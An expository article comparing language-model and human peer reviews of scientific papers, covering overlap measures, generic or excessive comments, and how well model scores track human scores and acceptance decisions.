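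But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in the human reviews (both counts seem to include praise). To adjust for this, Fichtl and colleagues cut every review of a paper down to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer had listed for it. They averaged the coverage over every possible choice of points to keep. GPT-5 was then roughly level with the humans, and all the reviewers fell within a narrow range.

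The lead shrinks so much because randomly shortening GPT-5's list also removes points that match the human's. Suppose GPT-5 lists 24 weaknesses and a human lists eight, one of which has exactly one counterpart in GPT-5's list. If GPT-5's list is cut to eight points at random, that counterpart has only a one-in-three chance of being kept.

Dropping points at random is a rather harsh way to shorten a review, however. A reviewer with room for only eight points would keep the important ones, which are more likely to match. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the human weaknesses by seriousness, and found that GPT-5 covered 46% of the essential ones, 34% of those it would be good to address, and 12% of the minor ones. Kim and colleagues had their agents choose which points to keep, and the agents matched a human's coverage with half as many points. Equal coverage at equal length therefore probably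 underestimates what a strong model can do when it has to be brief.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model raises more of the human reviewers' points when it may write more. They built a benchmark called PeerReview Bench from 78 of their papers. It measures how many of the human points that the scientists had rated highly an AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 covered 26.6% of them when allowed up to five points and 42.3% when allowed up to 15, though it wrote only 3.6 and 7.4 points on average. More points don't always help that much. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 39.0% with fewer than five points per paper, while OpenAIReview, a separate reviewing tool that runs on the same model, averaged 18.6 points and covered only 41.0%.

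Newer models did not clearly cover more than older ones on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.0% against 38.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 26.6% against 32.3% for GPT-5.2 under the five-point limit.

### One paper, many percentages

Imagine a paper with two human reviewers, A and B, who each make four points. They share one point, that the paper uses too few datasets. A model reviews the same paper and makes ten points. One is the complaint about datasets, one matches another of A's points, and one matches another of B's. The model also criticises a table that A criticised, but for a different reason. Neither reviewer made the other six points.

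| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's points that A also raised | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Model's points that A or B raised | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A's points that the model also raised | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| A's points that B also raised | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| A's points that the model also raised, if it keeps only four random points | 0.8 of 4 on average | 20% |
| A's points about a part of the paper that the model also criticised | 3 of 4 | 75% |
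| Matching pairs between the model and A | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Matching pairs between A and B | 1 of 16 | 6% |

The model raises half of A's criticisms, twice as many as B does, but only a fifth of the model's points also appear in A's review. Someone could therefore use the same three reviews to argue that agreement is high or low, depending on which figure they cite.

The 30.85% that Liang and colleagues report corresponds to the first row, and their 57.55% to the second. The 27.1% from Kim and colleagues corresponds to the third. Because 30.85% and 27.1% measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that models have got slightly worse since 2023. In the direction that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-4 covered 11.39% of the points that only one referee had made in journal reviews. The newer agents appear to have improved on that, though the two teams used different papers and matching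 rules.

Adding human reviewers raises the percentage in the second row, because each of the model's points has more human points it could match. It does not necessarily raise coverage, because the added reviewers also make more points to cover.

Measured coverage can depend as much on how strictly points are matched as on the factors above. Fichtl and colleagues recalculated their coverage results with two methods that need less computation. Counting shared words gave 13% coverage, compared with 37% for the model judge. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, gave 36%. Although the embedding method and the model judge gave similar averages, they often matched different pairs of criticisms, and their coverage figures for individual papers had a correlation of only 0.50. An average over many papers can therefore be fairly reliable even when the result for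 one paper, or the claim that two particular criticisms match, is much less so.

### AI reviewers repeat one another

Most of these studies compare one model with one or more humans. If a conference or journal used several models to save reviewers' time, it would also matter how much the models agree with each other. Kim and colleagues found that about 21% of pairs of points from two different AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two humans and about 5% for a human and an AI reviewer.

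When each point in one human's review is paired with each point in another's, only 3.4% of the pairs match. One human still covers 25.8% of another's points, because each point has nearly nine points in the other review that it could match, which gives about 0.3 matches per point. A point in an AI review has only about four points to match in another AI review, but 20.9% of those pairs match, which gives about 0.9 matches per point. AI reviewers therefore repeat one another about three times as much as humans do when measured by matches per point, and about six times as much when measured by the share of pairs that match.

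The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers. All three had the same prompt, which told them to look for the most serious problems and listed the criteria in order of priority. Human referees had no such limit, and their longer reports leave more room for individual concerns. If Kim and colleagues had asked the referees for their five most serious objections, these would probably have overlapped more than 3% of the time. Still, the scientists who read the reviews mentioned the repetition in 28 of their 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The three models also came from different companies, so three reviews from a single model might well be more alike.

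Replacing one human on a panel of three with an AI reviewer would make little difference to the variety of criticisms. Such a panel has three pairs of reviewers. If all three reviewers are human, about 3.4% of the pairs of points match. With one AI reviewer, two of the three reviewer pairs are mixed (one human and one AI), and the average rises to about 4.5%. With two AI reviewers, it rises to about 10%, because one pair consists of two models. With three, it reaches 21%. The figure for mixed pairs is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 9.0%, so the change from no AI reviewers to one could be larger or smaller.

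If a journal replaced all three referees with the AI panel, the authors would still hear about most of the same parts of their paper, but they would miss more than half of the referees' specific criticisms. They would also miss many of those criticisms with three new human referees. If each new referee raised 25.8% of the original points, independently of the others, the three together would raise 59%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some points are obvious and the new referees would tend to raise the same ones. The AI panel's 46.3% should therefore be compared with a figure below 59% rather than with 100%.

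Adding an AI reviewer to a full human panel avoids the loss, but with 4.2 points per review and 26% of them unmatched, authors would get only about one criticism that no human had made. A third human would add around five. By the same reasoning as before, the two other referees would cover at most about 45% of that person's 8.8 points, though some of the remaining points would be minor.

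## What models comment on, and how generic their comments are

Overlap figures count matching criticisms, whatever their subject. Scientists who dislike language-model reviews usually have other complaints: the comments are generic, shallow or badly weighted. People often treat these as one fault, but a review can have any of them without the others.

A generic comment could apply to many papers with little change, such as "the authors should test on more datasets". A shallow comment may be specific to the paper but doesn't engage with its method or reasoning. In reviewing a paper on a faster way to train image classifiers, for example, a reviewer might notice that a column in the results table has no units but never ask whether the speed-up came from the new method or from a faster computer. A badly weighted review of the same paper may contain only specific, well-reasoned comments, but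 devote four of its five points to missing documentation and never mention that another group published the same method last year.

### Swapping reviews between papers

To test whether GPT-4's comments were generic, Liang and colleagues replaced its review of each *Nature*-family paper with its review of another paper from the same journal and subject category, then measured the overlap with the human reviews again. The overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. In the same test on ICLR papers, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. If GPT-4 had been making the same few complaints about every paper, the swap would not have changed the overlap.

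The overlap that remained after the swap suggests that generic complaints matching by chance account for only about 1% of GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers at the journals and 10% at ICLR. The share is higher at ICLR probably because its papers are all about machine learning, so the same complaints apply to more of them.

The test can't assess the 60–70% of GPT-4's points that didn't match a given human's review before the swap. Suppose GPT-4 ended every review by asking for more discussion of the work's social impact, and human reviewers never did. That request would match no human comment before or after the swap.

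The test could also miss generic complaints that mention the paper's topic. "Test the protein model on more protein families" and "test the translation system on more languages" are the same complaint with different nouns, but a judge matching comments by meaning would probably not pair them.

Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who had volunteered to receive GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, and their opinions were less favorable. Of these researchers, 17.3% found the feedback about as specific as peer reviewers' comments, 14% found it more specific than many reviewers' comments, and 32.9% found it less specific than many but more specific than some. Liang and colleagues present these answers as further evidence that GPT-4 can write non-generic feedback. The answers do support that, but fewer than a third of the researchers rated GPT-4 as specific as peer reviewers or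 more specific than many of them. GPT-4's reviews could address the details of particular papers and still be less specific than most human reviews.

### Stock phrases and fine detail

Fichtl and colleagues list generic criticism among the weaknesses of language-model reviews, but one of their own measurements seems to contradict this. They used GranuScore, which rates how fine-grained a text is. Lower scores mean finer detail and higher scores mean more abstract statements:

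| Reviewer | ICLR 2026 | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Human reviewers | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.1 | 73.0 |

GPT-5's reviews were more detailed than the human ones at both venues. Generic criticism came mostly from the other two models, Llama and Qwen. Fichtl and colleagues searched the ICLR reviews for stock phrases that would fit almost any machine-learning paper, including requests for a "more comprehensive analysis", for comparison with more recent work, for real-world data, and for tests of hyperparameter sensitivity (how much the results depend on the training settings). Each phrase appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, 2 to 24 of Qwen's, and 0 to 8 of GPT-5's. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews.

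Llama's most common phrase appeared in 74% of its reviews, compared with 48% for Qwen, 16% for GPT-5 and at most 7% for the human reviewers. GPT-5's figure is still about twice the human one, but its reviews were more than seven times as long, so any given phrase had more chances to appear. The two findings are compatible because "generic" describes Llama's and Qwen's reviews well but GPT-5's poorly.

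GranuScore does not simply reward references to figures and tables. Qwen averaged 28 references per ICLR review to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, yet its reviews scored as coarse as Llama's, which averaged fewer than one. GPT-5 averaged 113, or about one every 30 words, while human reviewers averaged 1.3. All three models had the same instructions to cite sections, figures and tables and to keep only their least generic points, but Llama mostly did neither.

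Some of the generic text was policy or praise rather than criticism. ICLR's form lets a reviewer answer that a paper needs no ethics review, but Qwen's typical answer ran to more than 1,000 characters, much of it restating the conference's ethics policy. Five of Llama's 31 journal reviews contained a string of short sentences of praise, the longest with 64 sentences.

### Shallow comments

Depth is harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether a comment engages with the paper's reasoning. Even if a review names a table in every paragraph, its comments on those tables may all be requests for more rows.

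In 2023 Liang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often struggled to criticise the design of a method in depth. In 2024 Du and colleagues compared human and model reviews sentence by sentence and, according to Fichtl and colleagues, found that even the best models wrote significantly more unhelpful or flawed sentences than human reviewers did. In 2025 Ou and colleagues examined claims rather than sentences in *CLAIMCHECK*. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites this work as evidence that even advanced models have difficulty writing criticisms that are sound and grounded in what a paper claims.

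Newer agents have gone well beyond surface comments in at least some cases. The 45 scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues could add free-form comments, and 132 of these praised a specific strength of the AI reviewers. Of those 132, 45 were about statistics and methods, 28 about checking the authors' code, 27 about technical depth in the paper's own field, and 15 about spotting contradictions between sections.

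One of the papers reported large improvements in predicting which proteins interact. Researchers normally use validation data to choose the best version of a model and separate test data only for the final result. GPT-5.2 read the code and found that the authors had no validation data and had chosen the best version using the test data. The reported improvements could therefore be too high. The scientist rating this criticism confirmed it and noted that the code misleadingly labelled the test result as a validation score.

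In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned a statistical comparison of deaths during heatwaves before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, because it relied on about a dozen heatwaves in one period and ten in the other. The scientist called this a useful point that the human reviewers had missed, but pointed out a more serious problem with the test that Claude had missed. The comparison counted different regions in the same heatwave as independent observations, which would be wrong even with a large sample.

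Kim and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate strengths, so the cases show what the agents can do but not how often they do it. Better models explain only part of the change since 2023. The agents could also open the papers' code and supplementary files, while GPT-4 had received only text, and often only part of the paper. A scientist who praised another of GPT-5.2's code checks reported rarely checking code when reviewing because it took too long.

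### Which topics get attention

A reviewer can also make good individual comments and put the emphasis in the wrong place. To compare emphasis, Liang and colleagues sorted a random sample of comments on ICLR papers by hand into 11 aspects. These are the largest differences they describe:

| Aspect | GPT-4 compared with human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Implications of the research | 7.27 times more often |
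| Requests for more datasets | 2.19 times more often |
| Requests for ablation experiments | 6.71 times less often |
| Novelty | 10.69 times less often |

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of their method to see how much it contributes. Asking for a useful ablation takes more understanding of the method than asking for more datasets, because the reviewer has to know what the parts are and which of them might be unnecessary.

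Lack of knowledge is a better explanation for the gap on novelty than the prompt. A reviewer can't say that an idea is old without knowing the earlier work, and GPT-4 would have known little about the papers' most recent competitors, because Liang and colleagues deliberately chose papers that came after its training data ended in September 2021. The prompt is an unlikely cause, since it asked for a section on "significance and novelty". It may, however, explain some of the extra comments on implications, which are a natural way to fill a section on significance.

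Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers with reviews by three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The sample had 100 papers chosen for talks, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers on similar topics. Each model reviewed every paper without web access. The researchers converted each weakness listed by a human or a model into an embedding, then clustered the weaknesses by meaning into 14 themes, such as poor writing, weak theory, too few ablations, small-scale experiments and unreliable benchmarks.

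Humans and models raised several of the same main themes. Models complained more often than humans about inadequate comparisons with baselines, and less often about missing analysis of computing costs. Human reviewers may be considering whether their own groups could afford to use the method, though the study can't show this.

The themes are somewhat arbitrary. No number of themes was clearly right, and several reflect the papers' subjects as much as the type of complaint. One contains criticisms of reward design in reinforcement learning, and another is about defences against attackers. A complaint about a missing baseline in a paper on diffusion models (a common type of image generator) could end up in a theme about diffusion methods instead of the one about baselines. Complaints about limited novelty are also split between two themes, so the themes don't show whether the tenfold gap from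 2023 has closed.

Not all models neglect computing costs. "Computational cost" was one of the stock phrases that Fichtl and colleagues counted, so it appeared in at least 18% of Llama's ICLR reviews and at most 7% of the human ones. The topics that models emphasize seem to vary from model to model, and claims about what language models in general emphasize may soon be out of date.

The balance between praise and criticism varies too. Human reviewers in the same study listed 2.3 weaknesses for each strength and GPT-5 listed 1.6. Qwen (0.8) and Llama (0.6) listed more strengths than weaknesses. Llama described 27 of the 31 journal papers as "well-written".

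### Asking for more work

When Fichtl and colleagues extracted the weaknesses from each review, they also recorded whether the reviewer had explicitly asked the authors to do something about them:

| | Human | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses with a request attached | 69% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| *Share of those requests:* | | | | |
| New experiment | 21% | 31% | 30% | 30% |
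| New analysis of existing results | 15% | 30% | 22% | 31% |
| Clarification | 40% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Rewriting | 16% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

More than half of each model's requests were for new experiments or analyses, compared with 36% of the human requests. Human reviewers mostly asked authors to explain or rewrite something, which is usually less work.

The difference is larger per review because GPT-5 made many more points. If the 36 points in its typical review follow the ratio above, about 22 are weaknesses, and about 13 of those come with a request for a new experiment or analysis. The same calculation gives about two such requests for a human reviewer. These are rough figures, but an author who took every GPT-5 request seriously would have a lot of extra work.

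The prompts probably encouraged this. They asked for "constructive and actionable" criticism and told the models to state exactly what was missing if the experiments were insufficient. Kim and colleagues instead had agents write a claim and then support it with quotations and comments. The scientists in that study sometimes complained that the models didn't propose a remedy. For example, Gemini 3.0 Pro found an inconsistency in how an ecology paper projected the effects of more intensive farming, but did not suggest how to fix it. Whether a model proposes a remedy may depend largely on whether the prompt asks for one.

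The set-up can also make a model look negligent. The three models almost never asked for additional citations (0–1% of requests, compared with 4% for humans). They had no web search, and Fichtl and colleagues had removed the reference lists from the journal manuscripts and from 16 of the 50 ICLR papers, so for those papers the models could hardly tell which citations were missing.

### What scientists in other fields complained about

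Most of this evidence comes from machine learning. Even the 31 *Nature Communications* papers in the study by Fichtl and colleagues all had a term like "transformer" or "language model" in the title. The best evidence on other sciences is the set of comments that Kim and colleagues collected from physicists, biologists and health researchers. They sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types. The five most common types account for 189 of the comments, or 73%. This table lists those five and a rarer one:

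| Weakness | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 | GPT-5.2 asked particle physicists to publish details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal |
| Excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 | Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of brain disorders for using gene data from healthy donors, when no equivalent data from patients exist |
| Claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 | Claude Opus 4.5 said that an air-pollution study had not corrected a known bias, but the authors had spent eight lines and an equation on it |
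| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 | All three agents attacked the same comparison behind a claim that a new method needed 1,000 times less data |
| Vague or wordy comments, or no suggested fix | 24 | GPT-5.2 began its review of a brain-scanning paper with six paragraphs on biological safety |
| Using evidence from after the paper was written | 9 | Claude Opus 4.5 cited a 2024 analysis against a claim that the authors had made in 2022 |

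The two most common weaknesses are mainly about severity. The facts in these comments are usually right, but the reviewer treats an ordinary limitation as a serious flaw or asks for something the authors can't provide. In the brain-disorder example, the scientist agreed with Claude about the data but found the comment unhelpful because the authors couldn't act on it. A human referee might only have asked them to mention the limitation in their discussion.

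Deciding what is too severe takes judgment, and the scientists were not always clearly right. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for predicting worldwide species losses of up to 89% from models in which the factors of interest explained only 5–36% of the variation. The scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive. That answers the criticism for the 36% figure, but it is less clear that a model explaining 5% should support a global forecast, whatever is normal in the field. In another case, a scientist called GPT-5.2's criticism of a paper on bacterial communities "harsh, but correct".

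False claims that something is missing are a simpler fault, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the agents' limited memory. An agent may have to read the paper, its supplementary files, the code and web pages. When these exceed its memory, it replaces some of the text with a summary and loses details. This explanation is plausible for submissions with hundreds of code files, but it fits other cases less well. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The description was there, and the scientist thought Gemini had overlooked it because it had no subheading.

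The last weakness in the table comes mostly from the experiment's setup. The agents reviewed old papers with web search, so they could find later work that no reviewer at the time could have cited.

The counts show roughly what bothered the scientists, but they aren't error rates, because commenting on individual criticisms was optional. Kim and colleagues also describe the 16 weaknesses as ones that humans do not share, but the categories cover only comments about AI reviewers. At least one human referee seems to have had a similar fault. GPT-5.2 objected to the way the bacterial researchers kept reintroducing an invading species, and the scientist found this too harsh and said that one of the human reviewers had written something similar.

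### Why the faults occur

Some of these faults are less common in the strongest recent models, but not in all recent models. Llama 4 Scout, released two years after GPT-4, still wrote many comments that would fit almost any paper, while GPT-5, released the same year as Scout, mostly avoided them. Even agents that can inspect code and find subtle statistical errors make excessive demands and misread papers.

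Asking models for a complete list of problems may lead them to include trivial ones, but it can't be the only reason they judge severity poorly. ICLR advises reviewers to be "as comprehensive as possible", and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez copied that advice into their prompt. A model that follows it will mention every missing baseline. But Kim and colleagues limited their agents to five points, and excessive demands were still the second most common complaint.

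Another explanation, which Kim and colleagues give for the most common weakness, is that models don't know the conventions of specialised fields. The ecology example complicates this, because Claude acknowledged that low figures like these are common in similar analyses but still criticised the authors for them. The agents could also search the web for a field's conventions. In cases like this one, the model had the relevant fact but gave it less weight than an ecologist would.

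A third possible explanation is that models may learn stock phrases from past reviews in their training data and overuse them. For example, if 7% of reviewers ask about hyperparameter sensitivity and no other complaint is as common, a model that always makes the most typical complaint would ask about it in every review. Simple copying would not explain why GPT-4 mentioned novelty far less often than human reviewers did, or why Llama used stock phrases far more often. None of these studies varied the training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

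The comparison by Fichtl and colleagues is the best clue to which faults come from the model and which from the instructions, because its three models reviewed the same papers with the same prompts. The models differed enormously in how often they used stock phrases and referred to specific parts of the paper, so those habits depend heavily on the model. But all three attached a request to at least 97% of their criticisms, and close to 30% of those requests were for a new experiment. That habit must come from something the models had in common, and the prompt is the easiest of those shared factors to change.

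## How well model scores follow human scores and acceptance decisions

Reviewers also score the papers they read, so researchers can compare a model's scores with the human ones or with the venue's decisions. The results depend heavily on how they compare them. For example, a model can rank papers in nearly the right order but score them all far too high. Its scores can also be close to the human ones even if it has learned nothing about the papers.

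### Three ways to compare scores

Correlation measures whether papers that human reviewers score higher also tend to get higher scores from the model. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation uses only the rankings.

Average distance measures level. If the human average for a paper is 4 and the model gives it a 6, the distance is 2.

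The third measure, usually called the AUROC, uses the venue's decisions. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every accepted paper above every rejected one gives 1.

Here are six imaginary papers and three imaginary models:

| Paper | Human average | Generous model | Constant model | Coarse model |
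|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rejected) | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 (rejected) | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 (rejected) | 4 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4 (accepted) | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 5 (accepted) | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 (accepted) | 7 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |
| *Correlation with humans* | | 1.00 | undefined | 0.54 |
| *Average distance from humans* | | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| *Chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one* | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

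The generous model adds three points to every human score. It ranks the papers in the same order as the humans do, but its scores are further from theirs than those of either other model. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the scores by subtracting three from each.

The constant model gives every paper the overall average score. Its scores are twice as close to the human scores as the generous model's, but they are useless for choosing papers because they are all the same.

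The coarse model scores every accepted paper above every rejected one, but within each group it ranks the papers in the reverse of the human order. Its correlation with human scores is 0.54 over all six papers and −1 within each group.

### Right order, wrong level

GPT-5 scores papers somewhat like the generous model. Fichtl and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on their 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Reviewers that year could give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 meant slightly below the acceptance threshold and 6 slightly above it.

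| | Average for accepted papers | Average for rejected papers | Gap | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

GPT-5 gave the 50 papers an average score of 6.8, while the human reviewers gave them 4.3. GPT-5 scored the rejected papers higher than the humans scored the accepted ones. A conference that accepted every paper GPT-5 rated 6 or higher would probably accept most of the papers ICLR rejected.

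But GPT-5 ranked the papers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60 (Pearson 0.62). Fichtl and colleagues don't say how well another human would have done on the same papers, but the spread of the scores allows a rough estimate. The standard deviation was 1.9 points for individual human scores and about 1.24 for the papers' average scores. With 3.8 scores per paper, the averages would have had a standard deviation of 0.97 if reviewers' scores were unrelated and 1.9 if reviewers always agreed. The actual 1.24 implies a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers. By the formula for comparing one reviewer with a group, another human's scores would then correlate with the average at about 0.34.

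With only 50 papers, GPT-5's correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75, so it probably ranked these papers at least as well as another human reviewer would have. The human figure is low partly because that year's scores are from before the authors replied, and reviewers tend to agree more afterwards.

Subtracting 2.5 from each of GPT-5's scores would remove the inflation without changing the order of the papers. A similar adjustment would not help with Llama's scores, because Llama gave nearly every paper an 8. Llama's written comments were also enthusiastic. Fichtl and colleagues found phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution" in 47 of its 50 reviews, although the prompt did not ask whether to accept the paper. Similar phrases appeared in 16 of GPT-5's 50 reviews, 21 of Qwen's 50 and 44 of the 192 human reviews.

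### Telling good papers from the best ones

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used newer models and a larger sample, with equal numbers of rejected papers, posters and orals (talks). The middle score (median) for each group was:

| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

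All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably scored orals higher than posters. The study's test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers rather than the stated 300, so the medians and the direction of the differences are more reliable than the exact significance levels.

GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters scores close to the human averages, and they scored orals slightly lower than humans did. Gemini's scores were higher in all three groups, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which ICLR defines as "accept, good paper". Neither of the other models gave any rejected paper an 8.

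The failure to pick out the orals is less serious than it looks. Human scores separate orals from posters partly because area chairs read those scores before choosing the orals. A fairer comparison would use reviewers whose scores the area chairs never saw. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees chose outstanding papers separately, and their choices overlapped about as much as would be expected by chance. If a second group of experts can't identify the same papers, it isn't surprising that a model can't either.

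Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also compared the average of several human scores with a single score from each model. The human average can take values like 5.33, but each model could give only six scores and mostly used three. Claude might have given both an oral and a poster a 6 even if it would have scored the oral slightly higher on a finer scale. Averaging several of its reviews of each paper might have revealed a small difference, although the study didn't test this.

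None of the three models gave a 0 or a 10, while humans gave both. This doesn't necessarily show bad judgment, because the extreme values of a noisy quantity are partly luck, so predictions of it should vary less than the quantity itself. For example, if a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human averages whose standard deviation is 1.24, the predictions with the smallest squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 1.24, or about 0.74. GPT-5's scores in the study by Fichtl and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.0, which is higher than 0.74 but lower than that of the human scores.

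However, a narrow range of scores makes acceptance decisions harder. If a third of the papers have a 6, the conference needs some other way to choose among them. Fixed cut-offs also become unreliable, because a slight overall shift in the model's scores can move a large group of papers from one side to the other.

### Closer to the human average than a human is

The result that looks most impressive comes from measuring how close model scores are to human scores, instead of whether they rank papers in the same order. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, mainly studied whether a paper's wording affects a model's score, but they also compared models with humans on the original papers. They chose 504 papers from ICLR 2026, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the 21 subject areas.

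For each paper, they set aside one human reviewer and averaged the scores of the others. They then measured how close the remaining reviewer and each model came to that average, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

closeness = 1 − |reviewer's score − average of the other humans|

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average closeness of 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the human set aside. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were further from the average than that human.

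A reviewer who gave every paper the same middling score would also do well on this measure, so Claude's result doesn't necessarily mean that it reviews papers better than a typical human. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report how well such a reviewer would do, but the scores in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, from the same conference and year, allow an estimate. With one reviewer left out, the average of a paper's remaining scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across papers. If these averages follow a bell curve, they are typically about 1.1 points from the overall mean. On a ten-point scale, that gives a closeness of about 0.89, slightly higher than Claude's.

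The same figures give a predicted closeness of 0.84 for a human reviewer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found 0.835, so the estimate is probably about right. A human does worse than the constant score because human opinions of papers vary. Some of that variation reflects insight and some reflects personal taste, but taste reduces closeness more than insight increases it. A model can therefore beat humans on this measure just by giving cautious scores.

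*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested a constant score directly. The study had six models review 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main computational linguistics conferences. Scores there run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and about a third of the papers were rejected. The study used five prompts, ranging from a simple request for a review to one that gave the official guidelines and told the model to act as a senior expert.

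Hatzel and colleagues compared six models with a baseline that gave every paper a 2.5. The baseline was 0.68 points from the human average. The best combination of model and prompt, which used GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.65 points away. Averaged over the five prompts, all six models did worse than the baseline, with distances from 0.74 to 1.10 points.

The reported distance for humans is much smaller, at 0.25, but this probably isn't a fair comparison. On rejected papers the human distance was only 0.04, which is hard to believe when scores move in half-point steps and reviewers disagree as much as they do. Rejected papers in the collection had an average of 1.1 reviews, and when a paper has only one review, the distance between its score and the average is always zero. Papers with a single review probably explain the low figure.

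### How well scores predict the decision

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Giving every paper the same score would result in 50%.

This 71% can't be compared with the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found between two human reviewers ordering the same pair of papers. An accept-or-reject decision draws on several reviews, so it is less noisy than one reviewer's score. Pairs with one accepted and one rejected paper are also easier to order than random pairs.

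A better comparison is with the second committee at NeurIPS 2021, which had a balanced accuracy of 66% when the first committee's decisions counted as correct. If Claude's scores for accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, then 0.71 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most about 65%. The two figures are close, but Claude's is a little generous because it assumes the best possible cut-off, chosen with hindsight. The papers also come from different conferences.

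Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict acceptance. Using four-fifths of the papers, they fitted a curve that converts each model's scores into a probability of acceptance, which corrects for any general harshness or leniency. They tested the curve on the remaining papers using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). A lower Brier score is better. Half the papers were accepted, and predicting 50% for every paper gives 0.250.

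| | Average score (1–10) | Closeness to humans | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 0.882 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 0.811 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 0.791 | 0.238 |

Claude's predictions of acceptance decisions were about 14% better than always predicting a 50% chance of acceptance, while GPT-5.5's and Gemini's were only 3–5% better. GPT-5.5's scores were closer than Gemini's to the human scores, but its predictions of decisions were slightly worse. The difference is small, but it is another reason not to treat closeness to human scores as a measure of judgment.

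Inconsistency may partly explain why Gemini's scores are not close to human scores. When the researchers had each model review each of ten papers ten times, Gemini's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for Claude and GPT-5.5. Averaging several Gemini reviews would reduce this noise.

### Inflation varies by model and prompt

GPT-5, Llama and Qwen scored papers too generously, but GPT-5.5 was probably harsher than human reviewers. Its average score was 3.55, compared with the 4.3 that human reviewers gave in the sample used by Fichtl and colleagues.

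The prompt may explain some of the change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their models not to give vague or unconvincing sections the benefit of the doubt, and to lower the scores if an important section was weak. But the prompt can't explain all of it, because three other models with the same instructions still gave high scores. GLM 4.7 averaged 6.28, Gemma 3 averaged 7.12 and Qwen3 VL averaged 8.02. Qwen had averaged 7.9 under the very different prompts of Fichtl and colleagues, so its high scores seem to depend little on the prompt.

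In tests by Hatzel and colleagues, the prompt made a large difference to how closely models matched human scores. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's scores were 0.58 points from the human average with its best prompt and 0.88 points on average across all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model, and the best prompt for accepted papers was often not the best for rejected ones. A conference couldn't use a different prompt for each group, since it wouldn't yet know which papers it was going to accept.

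The same model can also give the same paper different scores on different runs. Hatzel and colleagues ran the four models with public weights three times on each paper. For 40.5% of papers, at least one run gave a different score from the others, and for 22.1% the scores differed by more than half a point. These changes mostly cancelled out over the whole collection, so the average distance and correlation barely changed between runs, but they can't cancel out for a paper that gets only one review from the model.

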